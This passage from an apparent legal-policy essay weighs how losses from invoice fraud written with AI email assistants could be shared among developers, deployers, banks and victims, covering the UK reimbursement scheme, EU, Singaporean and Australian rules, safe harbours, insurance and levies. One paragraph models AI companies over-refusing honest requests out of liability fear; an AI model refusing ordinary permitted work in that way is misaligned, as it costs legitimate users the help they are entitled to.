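If each company pays only for its own share of the fault, neither pays for the fraudster's share. The two careless companies then pay 12,000 between them, while the firm, which did nothing wrong, loses 48,000. Reallocating the fraudster's share to the companies compensates the firm in full but makes each company pay five times its own share. Both results assume that the companies are liable at all, which the limits on recovering purely financial loss often prevent.

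English law normally goes further than reallocation: when several wrongdoers are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them, who must then seek contributions from the others. The firm could claim the full 60,000 from the developer, probably the richest defendant. If the deployer were insolvent, the developer would bear the whole loss despite being only 5% at fault. Many US states have abolished or limited this rule.

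The US Restatement's volume on apportionment (2000) makes an exception that favours fraud victims. A defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages. Without this exception, a defendant who failed to guard against a crime would usually owe little, because courts usually assign most of the fault to the criminal.

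The exception seems fair for a deployer that kept an account open after a bank reported it, but harder to justify for a developer whose general safeguards were slightly worse than they should have been. Legislators could therefore exempt a defendant with less than, say, 10% of the fault from covering anyone else's share. If the deployer's payment stayed at 45,000, the developer would pay 3,000 and the firm would recover 48,000.

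The firm may also have been careless, for example by not calling its supplier on a known number. Suppose the court assigns 70% of the fault to the user, 15% to the deployer, 10% to the firm and 5% to the developer. If the other three parties share the user's missing 42,000 in proportion to their fault, the deployer pays 30,000 in total, the developer pays 10,000 and the firm bears 20,000. This treats a careless victim more fairly than making the companies cover the whole shortfall, but it requires a court to put exact percentages on very different kinds of fault.

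### Making banks and platforms pay

The UK avoids most of these calculations by making banks pay first. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the main terms. The victim normally receives the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100. The sending firm can refuse a claim if the customer did not take enough care, unless the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to avoid the scam.

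The scheme covers individuals, charities and microenterprises, meaning businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet. The four-employee firm in the example case would probably qualify. It would get back at least £59,900 of its £60,000, and nobody would need to establish who wrote the email or whether they used AI.

Frontier Economics, which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the scheme, estimates that the value of these frauds was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million.

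That margin could disappear if the scheme led fraudsters to switch to transfers abroad, which it doesn't cover. Fraud involving these transfers grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme caused all of that growth, and frauds that victims have yet to report fell by another £18 million, the result would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a net benefit likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

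The evaluation could not compare payment firms inside the scheme with similar firms outside it, because the rules applied to the whole market at once. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest rates before the scheme. Frontier Economics treats this as evidence that the scheme worked, though unusually high rates also tend to fall without a policy change. Most firms could manage the costs, but one firm's reimbursement bill rose by 2.6% of its revenue. An equal split can therefore be hard on a small company.

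The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that victims with qualifying claims got back 88% of their money, or £316 million, in the scheme's first 18 months. Frontier Economics' figure is lower, at 65% (up from 54% before the scheme), because it includes frauds the scheme doesn't cover. The PSR found no sign that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them, and payment firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, according to Frontier Economics, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

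The UK scheme doesn't make AI companies, online platforms or telecoms companies pay. Yet 69% of these frauds, accounting for 30% of the money lost, start on online platforms. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed therefore thought the scheme left out businesses well placed to prevent fraud. The PSR agrees that technology and telecoms companies must help prevent fraud, and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on the platforms fraudsters use.

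#### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation would make some platforms contribute. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament then still had to hold its second reading.

According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank would have to refund customers in full if a fraudster posing as one of its employees tricked them into approving a payment. The customer would have to tell the bank and the police. The refund rule doesn't help the firm in the example case, because the fraudster posed as a supplier.

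Article 83 may be more useful to the firm. In the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), the payer's bank must monitor a transfer for fraud before carrying it out, and the receiving bank must do so before releasing the money. A bank that does no monitoring is liable for the payer's loss. The payer's bank must also refund the transfer unless it can show that both banks monitored it. The firm would not have to prove what happened inside either bank, but it would get no refund under this rule if both had monitored the transfer and missed the fraud.

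Article 78 would let a bank recover some refunds from a hosting company that has lost its exemption from liability under the Digital Services Act for illegal content that led to the fraud. This covers refunds for unauthorised payments and for impersonation of the bank, so it would not cover the firm's false invoice.

PwC Legal lists hosting providers, very large online platforms and search engines among the businesses that the EU's payments package covers for the first time. AI developers are not on the list, and a company that offers an email assistant would rarely count as a hosting provider for the text the assistant generates.

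#### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. A bank that breached one of its listed duties, such as sending transaction alerts, bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company breached one of its own, such as filtering text messages with known malicious links, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

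This order is much easier to apply than percentages of fault. But the framework covers only phishing that leads to payments the victim did not authorise, so it would not help the firm, which made the payment itself. It doesn't apply to AI companies either.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 takes a broader approach. Companies in sectors that the government designates have duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from a company that breaches those duties. The first sectors chosen are banking, telecoms and certain digital platforms. AI companies are not included as a separate sector, but the government can designate more sectors and could probably cover some AI services that way.

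Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, argue that the companies that develop deepfake software should share liability with the people who create deepfakes and the social media platforms that host them. They accept that each party's share is difficult to determine, and that a victim would struggle to prove which step in the chain caused the loss. Their argument is more persuasive for software that imitates a particular person's face or voice than for software that writes business letters, because imitation has fewer innocent uses.

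### A safe harbour for AI companies

A legislator who wants AI companies to contribute could keep fault as the basis of liability and add a safe harbour, which protects any company that takes certain listed precautions. For the deployer of an email assistant, the list might include accepting fraud reports, reviewing accounts that show specific signs of fraud and keeping records that help the police identify a user. A developer might have to test whether its model helps users who say they intend to commit fraud, and give deployers the results.

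With a safe harbour, companies know in advance what they must do, and courts don't have to decide years later what reasonable care required. The company should have to prove that it took the precautions, because it holds the records. The proposed EU rule on payment monitoring also puts the burden of proof on banks.

A badly written list can do harm because companies have little reason to go beyond it, even when a cheap new precaution becomes available. They may also adopt a listed precaution that isn't worth its cost, such as the filter in the invented example, just for the legal protection. De Chiara and colleagues find a similar effect when the developer is liable only if the operator has checked the AI's answer. Operators then check too often, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. A regulator should therefore review the list regularly and require evidence that each precaution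 works.

Without a safe harbour, companies unsure what counts as reasonable care may refuse too many requests. Suppose that refusing every request to write about new bank details would prevent one fraud of 60,000 but block 10,000 honest messages. If each refusal wastes time worth 10 to an honest user, the refusals lose users 100,000 in total, more than the fraud. A company that would have to pay for the fraud may still refuse every request, because its customers bear the losses from refusals.

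### A duty to act on notice

A narrower rule would require deployers to examine a reported account and close it if the report is true, a duty missing from the EU AI Act. A deployer that missed a fixed deadline for doing so would pay for any fraud committed with the account afterwards. This would give companies no reason to refuse ordinary requests, because they would become liable only after a report.

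Such a duty does not help the first victims. A firm that pays a false invoice may not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks for payment weeks later. By then, the fraudster in variant C may have sent all 4,000 notices.

A victim also can't report an account without knowing which assistant wrote the email. A watermark in the text might identify the assistant if the fraudster hasn't removed it. Otherwise, the most useful reports would probably come from police who have seized a fraudster's computer, or from other AI companies that have closed accounts linked to the same person.

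Lui and Miglionico point out that the Digital Services Act requires people who ask a platform to remove content to explain why it is illegal, which is difficult for non-lawyers. A statement from the real supplier that the bank details aren't its own should be enough to report a false invoice. The account holder needs a quick way to reply, because a competitor could otherwise use false reports to cut off an honest bookkeeping service.

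### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory liability insurance would ensure that a small deployer could pay when a court held it liable, and insurers could charge careless companies more. But the defrauded firm would still have to prove its claim. Insurers would find it hard to set premiums because victims rarely know whether AI was involved. A single flaw in a popular model could also lead to claims against hundreds of deployers at once. Insurers may respond with exclusions, low limits or high premiums that new companies can't afford.

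The firm could instead insure itself against payment fraud. If its annual risk of losing 60,000 is 1 in 1,000, cover would cost 60 a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit, and the policy could pay out regardless of who wrote the email. This is a relatively simple way to compensate victims, but it gives AI companies no reason to prevent fraud unless the insurer can recover the payout from a careless AI company.

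A compensation fund, financed by a levy on AI companies, could pay victims without requiring them to prove fault. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, similarly compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. In the invented example, victims still lose 1.2 million a year despite the deployer's and the bank's checks. A levy to cover those losses would cost 1.20 a year for each of a million subscribers.

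Deciding who could claim would be harder. Someone hit by a driver who fled can usually show that a vehicle was involved, but a fraud victim often can't show that the fraudster used an AI writing tool. Few victims would qualify if the fund required proof, but without that requirement AI companies would also pay for frauds that people had written by hand. Only about 1% of reported losses from business email compromise come from complaints that mention AI, so the choice could greatly change the size of the levy.

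A flat levy also makes careful companies pay for careless ones. The levy could rise with the number of fraudulent accounts found at each company, but companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

### The shift to open-weight models

All four designs put most of the burden on companies that run models on their own computers. The developer of a free open-weight model has no accounts to close and may have no revenue to levy. If strict rules made online assistants expensive or quick to refuse requests, some users would switch to models they could run themselves, and fraudsters would have the strongest reason to do so.

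Reimbursement by banks works whichever tool the fraudster used. A legislator could also let banks recover the money from an AI company that was at fault, much as the EU proposes for hosting companies. Under a 50:50 split like the UK's, the sending and receiving banks would each first pay about 30,000 of the firm's loss.

In variant A, where the request looks innocent, the banks would have no claim against an AI company. They would usually have none in variant B either, where the user states the fraudulent purpose, unless the deployer or developer knew that the assistant regularly helped such users. In variant C, the banks could recover from a deployer that ignored a report about the account before the assistant wrote the email to the firm. A court should reduce the award if either bank ignored a warning of its own, for instance about the receiving account. In variant D, where the fraudster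 runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the banks would normally bear the whole loss.
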